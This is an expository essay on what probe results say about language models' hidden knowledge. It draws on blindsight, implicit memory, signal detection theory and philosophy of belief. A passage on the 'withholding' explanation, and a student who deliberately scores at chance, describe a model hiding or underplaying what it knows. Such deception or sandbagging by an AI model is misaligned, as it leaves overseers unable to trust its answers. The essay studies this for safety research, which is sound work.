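# Implicit and explicit knowledge: what blindsight and memory research say about probe results in language models

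## Probe results and implicit knowledge: the background

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. The model answered YES every time and scored exactly 50%, because half of the conclusions did not follow. Yet a simple classifier using the numbers inside the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly.

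A classifier of this kind is usually called a probe. Several well-known papers since 2022 have made some form of the claim that when a probe recovers an answer the model fails to give, the model knows more than it says. Psychologists have long dealt with similar inferences about people. Some patients with brain injuries deny seeing a light and then point to it, and most people have at some time failed to recall a name while insisting that they would recognize it. Research on such cases has shown that only some inferences from a gap between performance and report are sound. Only part of what psychologists have learned applies to language models.

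### From text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running again.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text. Each token starts as a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from the lists at earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at that one position. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it, so the list after layer 20 is the starting list plus everything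 the twenty layers have added.

A hidden state is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 20-token question produces about 2.6 million numbers before the model answers. Attention in these models only reaches backward, so only the last position has access to the whole question. The computation there determines the next token, and many probing studies take their hidden states from that position.

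After the final layer the model multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, then

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so only differences between scores matter. For a yes-or-no question the difference of interest is the output margin: the score for YES minus the score for NO.

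Suppose the two scores are 5 and 3 on one question. The margin is 2, and YES is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as NO. On another question the scores are 4.5 and 4, the margin is 0.5, and YES is only 1.65 times as probable. If the model always picks the likelier of the two tokens, both questions get the same YES. The answer preserves the sign of the margin and loses its size, and the margin is itself a single number computed from thousands, so information can drop out at either step. (Many systems don't always pick the likeliest token. They draw one at random according to the probabilities, and then the same question can get different answers on different runs.)

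### Training and testing a probe

Researchers were already training classifiers on the internal representations of language systems in 2015. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) did this with image-recognition networks. They called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe is trained separately, so its training does not change the model, just as a thermometer should not change the temperature it measures.

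A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For the logic test, a researcher runs the model on problems with known answers, saves one hidden state from each, and labels it valid or invalid. Training adjusts the probe's weights until $p$ is high for valid cases and low for invalid ones.

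A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred examples. Its score on its training examples is therefore nearly worthless, and researchers have to test it on cases outside the training set. How much those cases differ from the training set also matters, because a probe that only handles new problems of a familiar form may have learned the form. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by testing each probe on a logical structure that was absent from its training set.

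Even a good score on held-out cases needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One baseline is a network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, error on test images was 8% at the input and only 2% deeper in the network. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its random layers happened to spread the images out in a way that made them easier for a probe to classify.

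Another comparison, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, tests for memorization. They gave words random labels, so that a probe could only succeed by memorizing which word had which label. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success may come from memorizing words. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure and more complicated ones badly, which is one reason linear probes are popular.

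Alain and Bengio also point out that each layer can only preserve or lose information about the input, not add to it, which bears on the word "knows". They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of an image file of the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person in danger can only use the photograph.

The same goes for the logic test, where the premises and the conclusion together determine the right verdict. In that thin sense, the verdict is "in" the text before the model processes it. A successful probe also shows that, somewhere in the network, the information has taken a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

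### AUC

Probing studies often report AUC instead of accuracy, because accuracy depends on the chosen cutoff between yes and no. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained AUC to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

For example, a probe might score six conclusions. The three valid ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three invalid ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each valid conclusion with each invalid one gives nine pairs. The valid conclusion scores higher in eight of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

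With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe gets four of the six right. With a cutoff at 0.35 it gets five. Now put the cutoff at 0.1. Every conclusion clears it, every verdict is YES, accuracy falls to 50%, and the AUC is still 0.89, because the order of the scores has not changed. A system can therefore rank cases well and still give the same answer to all of them. (The bare answers, with nothing but YES in them, have an AUC of 0.5: every pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half.)

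AUC stands for "area under the curve". According to *Classification*, a page from a Google online course, the curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the cutoff changes, and its full name, the receiver operating characteristic, comes from wartime radar. Psychologists use the same curve to study human perception.

### Early claims that models know more than they say

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the hidden states of two language models, and tested it each time on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for the other. Asking the first model whether each sentence was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did barely better than guessing.

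In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched the hidden states, without using labels, for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Their method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When they filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while the method's did not fall.

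Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model can encode the right answer to a question and still keep producing a wrong one.

These results are real, but the gap is often smaller than the titles suggest. The 67.2% in Burns and colleagues' comparison is a corrected figure. Some of their models heavily favored one answer, so they moved the cutoff until the answers split evenly. Without that correction, the models scored 62.8%. Moving the cutoff, which doesn't require looking inside the model, therefore closed about half of the gap between the raw answers and the method's 71.2%.

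Azaria and Mitchell's model also favored one answer, "true", but the gap remained after they corrected for this, with the model's verdicts still near chance. The model may have hidden something, or it may simply have handled the prompt badly, as it was a 2022 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Their classifier also had trouble with its cutoff. On sentences the model had written, its accuracy at one layer was only 64% despite an AUC of 0.76, and choosing a new cutoff on a separate set of sentences raised the accuracy to 71%.

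### Implicit and explicit knowledge in people

Psychologists call knowledge explicit when a person can consciously bring it to mind, and usually report it, and implicit when it affects what the person does without such awareness. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, made this distinction for memory. A person shows explicit memory when they consciously recollect a recent event, and implicit memory when the event improves their performance on some test without conscious recollection.

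A patient with amnesia studies a list of words that includes "garden". Minutes later, the patient doesn't remember the word, or even that there was a list. But when asked to complete GAR___ with whatever word comes to mind, the patient is more likely to write "garden" than someone who never saw the list.

Blindsight is a similar gap in vision that can follow damage to the part of the brain's cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. A person with blindsight reports seeing nothing in one region of the visual field. But when an experimenter flashes a light there and insists that the person guess whether it was up or down, they are right far more often than they would be by chance.

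The feeling of knowing is a judgment people make when they cannot recall something. For example, someone may be unable to name the author of a novel but confident of picking the name from a list of four. An experimenter can test this prediction by showing them the list.

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot recall a word but feels sure they know it. For example, someone trying to name the instrument that sailors used to measure the height of the sun may be certain that it begins with an S, and think of "sexton" before remembering "sextant".

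The patients with blindsight or amnesia perform well but deny having anything to go on, while the people groping for a name say they know it but cannot produce it. The model in the logic test fits neither pattern, because its answers carried no information about validity and it made no claim to know or not to know. Psychologists infer implicit knowledge from something the person does, such as guessing or completing a word. A probe, by contrast, is a separate tool that researchers train, and it can find information that nothing in the model's behavior shows.

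### Four explanations for a gap

A probe can succeed where the answer fails for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The model may rank the cases well but have its cutoff in the wrong place. This was most of the problem in the logic test, where the output margin had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe, but every margin fell on the YES side. Moving the cutoff fixes this and requires access only to the model's output scores, not its hidden states.

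Another possibility is that the model has the information but the question doesn't elicit it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and found that, on some questions, a model mostly repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. This looks more like a retrieval failure, so different wording, a hint, a list of options or room to reason step by step might help. Moving a yes-or-no cutoff will not help when the model has to produce a name.

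Probes sometimes pick up something other than the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which can be identified from the text alone. If a probe cannot beat a baseline like that, its results are not evidence that the model has hidden knowledge or that anything in the model needs repair.

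Safety researchers worry most about the explanation that the model withholds what it knows. Researchers can produce a simple version of this by telling a model to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) compares models that answer a factual question directly, such as one about the capital of Australia, with models instructed to lie. Lying without instructions is harder to establish. A false statement is only a lie if the speaker believes otherwise, so *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first looks for an answer that a model gives consistently across related questions and treats that as its belief. Whether language models have beliefs in the required sense is still disputed. If a model does withhold what it knows, people should stop relying on its answers in that area and find out what in its training or prompt produces the behavior. A new cutoff might correct the scores on one test without removing the cause.

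Anyone judging a claim of hidden knowledge can work through the possibilities in order. The first step is to clarify the claim, because "the model knows it" can mean four different things. The second is to consider the response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before a system says yes. The long argument over blindsight is largely about this criterion, and for a language model, examining it means comparing the probe with the model's own answer probabilities. The next step, drawn from research on implicit memory, is to check whether the probe and the answer were tested in the same way. Tip-of-the-tongue states also suggest trying cues and recognition before giving up on recall. The model's statements about its own knowledge then need to be checked against its performance, as a person's feeling of knowing does. The last experiment is to change the information inside the model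 and see whether its behavior changes to match. The final question is which assumptions behind the human tests fail for a language model.

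## Four things that "the model knows it" can mean

Saying that a model knows an answer can mean that the answer is decodable, used, expressed or reported. Each claim needs different evidence, and none of the first three guarantees the next.

Information is decodable if a classifier outside the system can recover it from the system's internal state. A probe shows this for a model, and a classifier trained on brain scans can show it for a person. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues, who scanned volunteers while they told shapes apart. In one region of visual cortex, the shape's category was decodable only when the volunteer answered correctly. In the regions that map the visual field point by point, it was decodable whether the answer was right or wrong, which suggests that the answer did not depend on those regions. In artificial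 networks, the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used is Alain and Bengio's untrained network, which had never learned to do anything with digits.

A system uses a piece of information if changing that information inside the system changes its behavior in the way the content predicts. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes how Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz moved a patch of dots sideways in one copy, they saw the patch in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. Their brains were using the difference between the two images. In a model, researchers can edit the hidden state directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that has just processed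 the word "People" and will probably continue with "are". If someone changes plural to singular inside the model and "is" becomes more likely, the model was using that information.

Information is expressed if some test of behavior or output probabilities shows it. A system can use information that no test has shown so far. Suppose a student knows every answer on a 40-question true-false exam, wants to look ignorant, and deliberately gets exactly 20 right. Guessing would give the same score on average, but the student is using the knowledge, and changing the student's mind about a fact would change the answer to that question. A different test, such as one with a prize for a perfect score, might bring the knowledge out. The same could happen with a model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a truthful system and a deceptive one equally, though the two would behave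 quite differently.

Information is reported if the system says that it has the information or would recognize it. Stich describes experiments in which Hess showed men two almost identical photos of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photo but generally couldn't name any difference. Their preferences expressed a difference that they did not report. Similarly, the output margin in the logic test expressed validity, but the model did not report it. Both people and models also sometimes claim knowledge they don't have.

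### From decodable to represented

Many researchers infer that a system represents whatever they can decode from it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference "the decoder's dictum" and quote several neuroscientists who rely on it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states a strong version for language models, in which a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict that property from the model's internal states.

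The argument for the dictum is reasonable. If a classifier can use brain activity to tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, its later stages must be able to decode those patterns. A neuron that receives signals from many others roughly computes a weighted sum of them, as a linear classifier does. So the brain should be able to recover whatever a linear classifier can.

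Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A linear classifier will find almost any weighted sum that separates the conditions, and nothing in its training favors the one the brain uses.

For example, a camera at a parking garage photographs each car, and software reads the license plate and opens the gate. The photos also show a post of known height and its shadow. A separate program can work out the time of day from the shadow's length and direction, given the place and date. The time is therefore decodable from the photo, but the gate works the same way at every hour, and painting over the shadow in the photo would not affect it.

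We can then add a lamp that turns on when the photo's average brightness falls below some level. The system now uses something related to the time of day, and the shadow program is as accurate as before. But if someone paints over the shadow, the program fails and the lamp keeps working. The program and the lamp use different features of the photo, which we couldn't tell from the program's accuracy.

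Ritchie and colleagues cite a case from brain research in which a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from MT+, an area specialized for motion. Most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, and fewer than half of those in V1 do. The classifier probably picked up a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Anyone who took the most decodable region to be the brain's motion area would have been wrong, and researchers who use the best probe to find the layer where a model "stores" something take the same risk.

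A classifier may recover the right information in a different format from the one the system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the system stored numbers in binary, and the researchers decoded them using features of their decimal form. Decoding worked because each format maps systematically onto the other.

Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain brain areas strongly represent the identity of a face, yet a classifier using scans of those areas could not recover it.

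Part of this objection carries over to language models. A brain scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, so a classifier may pick up something that no neuron receives. A hidden state, by contrast, contains the numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer starts by taking weighted sums of them. Finding information in a hidden state with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the model could use it than the same result from a brain scan would be for a person. It is still poor evidence that the model does use the information, because a list of 4,096 numbers can vary in many ways and later layers need not respond to all of them.

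### Representing what one cannot act on

Whether a system can represent information that it cannot act on depends on what "represent" means. For Ritchie and colleagues, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of it. Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, similarly requires internal states that relate to the world in a way the system can use and that interact in processes serving some task. By these standards, the shadow in the photo is not a representation for the gate.

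*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a less demanding tradition, in which something represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, probe results are direct evidence of what models represent, but the standard for representation is very easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's internal states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. If that is right, this view implies that the printed sentence represents its own grammar as well as any model does.

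Information can also be present in a form that later stages can't use, like the lion in Alain and Bengio's raw image file. The brain has to reformat the eye's signals before they can guide the hand, and a transformer can do something similar from layer to layer, so information that is unusable at layer 5 may be usable at layer 20. A claim that a model "can't act on" some information should specify whether the information is unused at that layer or anywhere in the model.

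On Stich's deflationary view, a state represents a fact to the degree that its causes and effects resemble those of a belief in that fact. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purpose of the inquiry. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the state's effects on the model's behavior matter most.

### Philosophical standards for knowledge and belief

Stich distinguished beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Fluent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, so presumably something in their heads stores information about the grammar, but they cannot state the rules or reason with them. Stich gives the example of a person who comes to believe that if a certain rule holds, then Chomsky is mistaken. This person will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if they also believe the rule,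 but not if the rule is merely stored in the machinery that processes language. People can report their beliefs and combine them with almost any other belief, whereas subdoxastic states feed into only a few specialized judgments.

This gives a practical test for models. In the earlier logic problems, we can tell the model to name a fruit if the conclusion follows and a metal if it doesn't. If validity is decodable but has no effect on the choice, or on any other task that depends on it, the information is at best subdoxastic.

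Stich makes an exception for states that something is actively blocking. People might accept that a person has a belief they can't report if there were evidence of a mechanism suppressing it. When a probe finds information that a language model's answer doesn't reflect, the model may have learned to withhold it, which is closer to a blocked belief. The information may also never have had a path to the answer, in which case nothing is blocking it and the exception doesn't apply.

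A philosophy blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case that has one of Stich's two features without the other. A person is consciously disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true, and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Such cases may be common in models. A model could state a fact when asked and then fail to apply it in its next answer, so a good result on one of Stich's features shouldn't count as a result on the other.

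The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies set a different standard for what they called tacit knowledge. Evans imagined a small language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. Two speakers understand all hundred, but one might have learned each sentence's meaning separately, while the other might have learned the twenty words and how to combine them. If an injury destroys the second speaker's grasp of one name, that speaker should lose all ten sentences containing it, whereas the first speaker could lose any one of them alone. The second speaker has tacit knowledge of the name's meaning because a single internal cause underlies their understanding of all ten sentences. A state can meet this standard even if the speaker can't report it or use it in general reasoning, so it can still be subdoxastic.

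Ned Block's notion of access, from his 1995 paper *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, is more demanding. A person has access to information when it is "poised", or ready before anyone asks for it, for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Someone who can use the information only when told to guess does not have access to it in this sense. Block did not treat speech as essential, because he wanted animals to qualify. To establish access in a language model, a researcher would need to show that the same information guides several kinds of task without special prompting, which a probe does not test.

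Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner, in *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999), distinguished grades of explicitness. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for people to notice it, and they then respond faster to "bread". Their minds have represented a meaning, but perhaps not the fact that the word in front of them had that meaning. At a higher grade, the whole fact is explicit. At the next, the person also represents their attitude to the fact, for instance that it is seen rather than imagined. At the highest grade, they also represent themselves as the one who sees it, and on this theory the knowledge is conscious only then.

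A probe that separates true statements from false ones reaches the bottom of this scale at best, because it recovers only a property. The scale also misleads when people take a model's output at the top level as evidence of the levels below. A person who sincerely says "I know that the word was butter" has also represented the word's meaning. A language model has learned from text full of sentences that begin with "I know", so it can produce such a sentence without that representation.

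Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that the theory leaves implicit knowledge with no effects of its own, because it attributes every observed effect to a representation just explicit enough to produce it. Dienes and Perner replied that, on their account, implicit knowledge does have effects. In the example, the meaning "butter" is explicit enough to speed up a response, but the knowledge is implicit because the rest of the fact is missing. The dispute matters for probes because it shows that knowledge can be implicit and still affect behavior.

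### The unconfident examinee

Colin Radford's *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966) describes a French Canadian who is certain he knows no English history. When pressed to answer some questions anyway, he correctly gives 1603 as the year Elizabeth I died. He gets several other answers right too, though he thinks they are all guesses. He learned the dates long ago but has forgotten learning them.

Radford concluded that the man knows when Elizabeth died, even though he doesn't believe that he knows it and isn't sure enough of the date to count as believing it. Luck is a poor explanation for his answers, because if each question had 50 plausible years to choose from, the chance of guessing at least three out of five correctly would be about 1 in 13,000. He has retained what he learned, and his answers come from it.

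Other philosophers reply that the man lacks knowledge. He is aware of no reason to prefer 1603 to 1605, and he gives his right answers with no more confidence than his wrong ones. If something important depended on the date, he could not responsibly act on his answer, and neither could anyone who had only his word. On this view, he has a memory trace that influences his guesses, but he doesn't know the date until he learns that his guesses are reliable.

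Both sides accept that the man expresses the date and does not report knowing it. They disagree about whether that is enough to say he knows it. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the easiest argument that language models have beliefs is that they know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a special kind of belief. If Radford is right that knowing something does not require believing it, this argument fails.

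Radford's case gives less support to claims based on probes than it might seem to, because the examinee produces the date himself. He resembles a model that gives the right answer while disclaiming any knowledge of it. Someone who thinks the examinee knows the date can consistently deny that a model knows the answer when only a trained classifier can extract it from the model's hidden states.

### Standards written for language models

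Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. Testing this explanation requires knowing what it means for a model to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for representing a property: the hidden states carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the hidden states can in principle misrepresent it.

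A good probe satisfies the information criterion. In the usual notation,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ before anyone looks at the hidden state $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterward. If half the conclusions in a logic test are valid, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the true labels, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A loss of 0.2 bits therefore guarantees at least 0.8 bits of information. A high loss guarantees very little and does not rule much out, since a better probe might exist.

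The use criterion requires an intervention. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so Harding takes all the successful probes that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The researcher then alters the hidden state so that all these probes predict the property with less confidence, without changing anything else. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information. Isolating the change is difficult because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once.

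Harding includes the possibility of error as a criterion because people usually want to explain a model's failures, as with "waltzes". *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include this criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that Harding ties every representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general.

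Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. The first is accuracy on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They had earlier tested the probes from Azaria and Mitchell's study on statements containing "not", which the original data lacked. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they included some negated sentences in the training, so the probes were not detecting truth in general.

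Their coherence standard addresses this. A representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rewording a sentence should not change how it is marked. Coherence alone is still too weak, because a property such as "most Westerners believe it" could be about as coherent as truth. So they also require uniformity, which means one decoding method should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. They cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

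Their last standard is that the model uses the representation as it would use a belief. Suppose a researcher pushes a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. The model should then be more inclined to recommend a newspaper when asked what to carry in the rain. This is harder to test than a switch from "are" to "is", because the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing that meets their standards. A model could also meet all four without ever reporting the belief.

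*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a nearly opposite, behavioral standard from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. On this standard, a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. No probe can reveal a hidden belief, because the model's consistent answers settle what it believes. The model in the logic test, which answered YES to everything, would count as believing that every conclusion followed. The standard is useful for predicting what a model will say, but it can't be used to find out whether the model is lying.

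*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account of tacit knowledge to language models. The account requires meaningful inputs and outputs, a common internal cause behind each meaningful pattern of answers, and a shared feature of the inputs that engages this cause. Suppose one model has separately memorized the answer to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, while another uses a single internal factor to answer them all. The two models may give identical answers, and a probe could score equally well on both. But changing that factor in the second model should change all its answers about the tower's location without changing its answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

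Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his requirements, because a network represents the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that similar representations are enough, as long as they lead to the same processing. She cites what she calls preliminary evidence from Meng and colleagues, who edited single facts inside a model and found that the changes mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts mostly unchanged. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work, edits at other places in the model succeeded about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact.

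## Blindsight and the response criterion

People with blindsight use visual information they do not report having. Pöppel, Held and Frost published the first demonstration in 1973. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, their patients had damage at the back of the brain and insisted that they could see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they could locate stimuli there when asked to guess.

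A year later, Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient they called DB. As *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts, DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and these movements matched the target only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for large targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. An experimenter who tested only his eye movements would have concluded that DB had very little vision left on that side.

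Much of the later debate is about another patient, GY, whose history Phillips gives in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). A traffic accident at the age of eight led to the loss of nearly all the primary visual cortex in GY's left hemisphere, which serves the right side of the visual field. Only a small part serving the center of his gaze survived. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he said, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In the standard clinical test, where patients press a button when they see a light, GY almost never pressed for lights on his right. But in some experiments he could tell almost perfectly which way something was moving on that side.

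Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) tested whether GY could detect a black disc. Each trial had two 600-millisecond intervals. The disc flashed three times during one of them, and GY had to say which one. When the experimenters told him in advance where the disc would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another. He reported being aware of something on only 65% of trials at the first location and 62% at the second. At the first location, he therefore reported no awareness on 35% of trials and made errors on 2%. Even if every error fell on a trial without awareness, he was right on 33 out of every 35 such trials, or 94%.

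### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists had argued about results like this long before blindsight. In 1898, Sidis reported that people who said they could not see a dim or distant stimulus still guessed what it was better than chance. He took this as evidence of a second, "subwaking" self. Later critics had a simpler explanation, which was that the people saw the stimulus faintly, well enough to guess but not well enough to say they had seen it. Campion, Latto and Smith made the same objection to blindsight in 1983.

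Signal detection theory makes this objection precise. Suppose an observer has to say whether a light flashed. On each trial, the visual system produces some amount of evidence for a flash. A flash raises the evidence on average, but the amount varies at random, so a blank trial sometimes produces more evidence than a flash. In the standard model, the evidence follows one bell curve on blank trials and another, of equal width, on flash trials.

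Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds some level. The response criterion, c, is how far that level is from the midpoint between the curves. When c is 0, the observer favors neither answer, and a positive c means the observer needs strong evidence to say yes.

We can calculate both from two observed rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of flashes that get a yes, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of blanks that get a yes:

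$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

For an observer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 2, the flash curve is centered 1 standard deviation above the midpoint and the blank curve 1 below. The criterion is 2 standard deviations above the midpoint, which puts it 1 above the average flash and 3 above the average blank. The observer therefore says yes to about 16% of flashes and 0.1% of blanks. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is about 58%, and most of the correct answers are denials on blank trials. Someone who looked only at the flash trials would see the observer miss about 84 out of 100.

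Now give the same observer a forced choice between two intervals, one with a flash and one without. The observer no longer needs a criterion and can simply pick the interval with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages 2, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ because both amounts vary. The observer is right whenever the difference favors the flash:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

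Here $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. The same evidence therefore yields 58% in one test and 92% in the other. On many trials the observer would say there was no flash in either interval and still choose correctly, because the evidence in both intervals can fall short of the criterion while being clearly stronger in one.

The strict criterion explains most of this gap. With a neutral criterion, the observer would score 84% in the yes-no test. The remaining 8 points come from the forced-choice test, which gives the observer a flash and a blank to compare on every trial.

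### AUC and forced choice

In a forced-choice test, an observer gets one positive case and one negative case and picks the one with more evidence. Forced-choice accuracy therefore equals AUC, the chance that the positive case ranks higher. In the example, both are 0.92. They are equal whatever the shape of the two curves, as long as the observer always picks the case with more evidence.

This causes trouble in probing studies that set a probe's AUC beside a model's yes-no accuracy. Imagine a language model whose output margins have a d′ of 2 and a c of −2, so that it answers YES far too readily. It gets 58% right. A researcher trains a probe on its hidden states and reports an AUC of 0.92. The probe seems to know much more than the model, but the model's own margins also have an AUC of 0.92. The researcher has given the probe the equivalent of GY's forced-choice test and the model the equivalent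 of his clinical one. (The logic test came close to this.)

Correcting the model's cutoff would not make the comparison fair either. It would raise the model's accuracy to 84%, which still looks worse than an AUC of 0.92. A fair comparison uses AUC for both the model and the probe, or accuracy for both with cutoffs chosen in the same way.

### Azzopardi and Cowey's measurements

If blindsight were only a matter of response criterion, GY should be equally sensitive in both kinds of test. Azzopardi and Cowey checked this in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997) and again in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998).

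To compare the two tests, they had to allow for the advantage of forced choice. Researchers can calculate a d′ for forced choice by treating "first interval" as a yes. When the flash comes first, the evidence in the first interval exceeds the evidence in the second by d′ on average. When it comes second, the average difference is −d′. The two averages are 2d′ apart and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so

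$$d'_{\text{forced choice}} = \sqrt{2}\; d'_{\text{yes-no}}$$

An observer with a yes-no d′ of 2 should therefore have a forced-choice d′ of about 2.83. A higher figure would suggest that the observer uses evidence in forced choice that they don't use in their yes-no answers.

GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes-no test and about 0 in forced choice. Azzopardi and Cowey point out that a difference this large could by itself produce apparent blindsight when researchers only count correct answers. It was enough to explain GY's results for moving targets, since his sensitivity was the same in both tests once they had allowed for the format. It was not enough to explain his results for static targets, where his sensitivity was higher in forced choice than his yes-no answers predicted. People with normal vision showed no such difference in sensitivity.

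In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015), Yoshida and Isa report the same gap in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. The monkeys were biased toward yes, while GY was biased toward no, so a strict criterion cannot explain the gap in both. They also point out that GY was reporting awareness when he said yes, whereas the monkeys were trying to earn a reward. When experimenters told GY to guess whenever he was unsure, his bias toward no disappeared.

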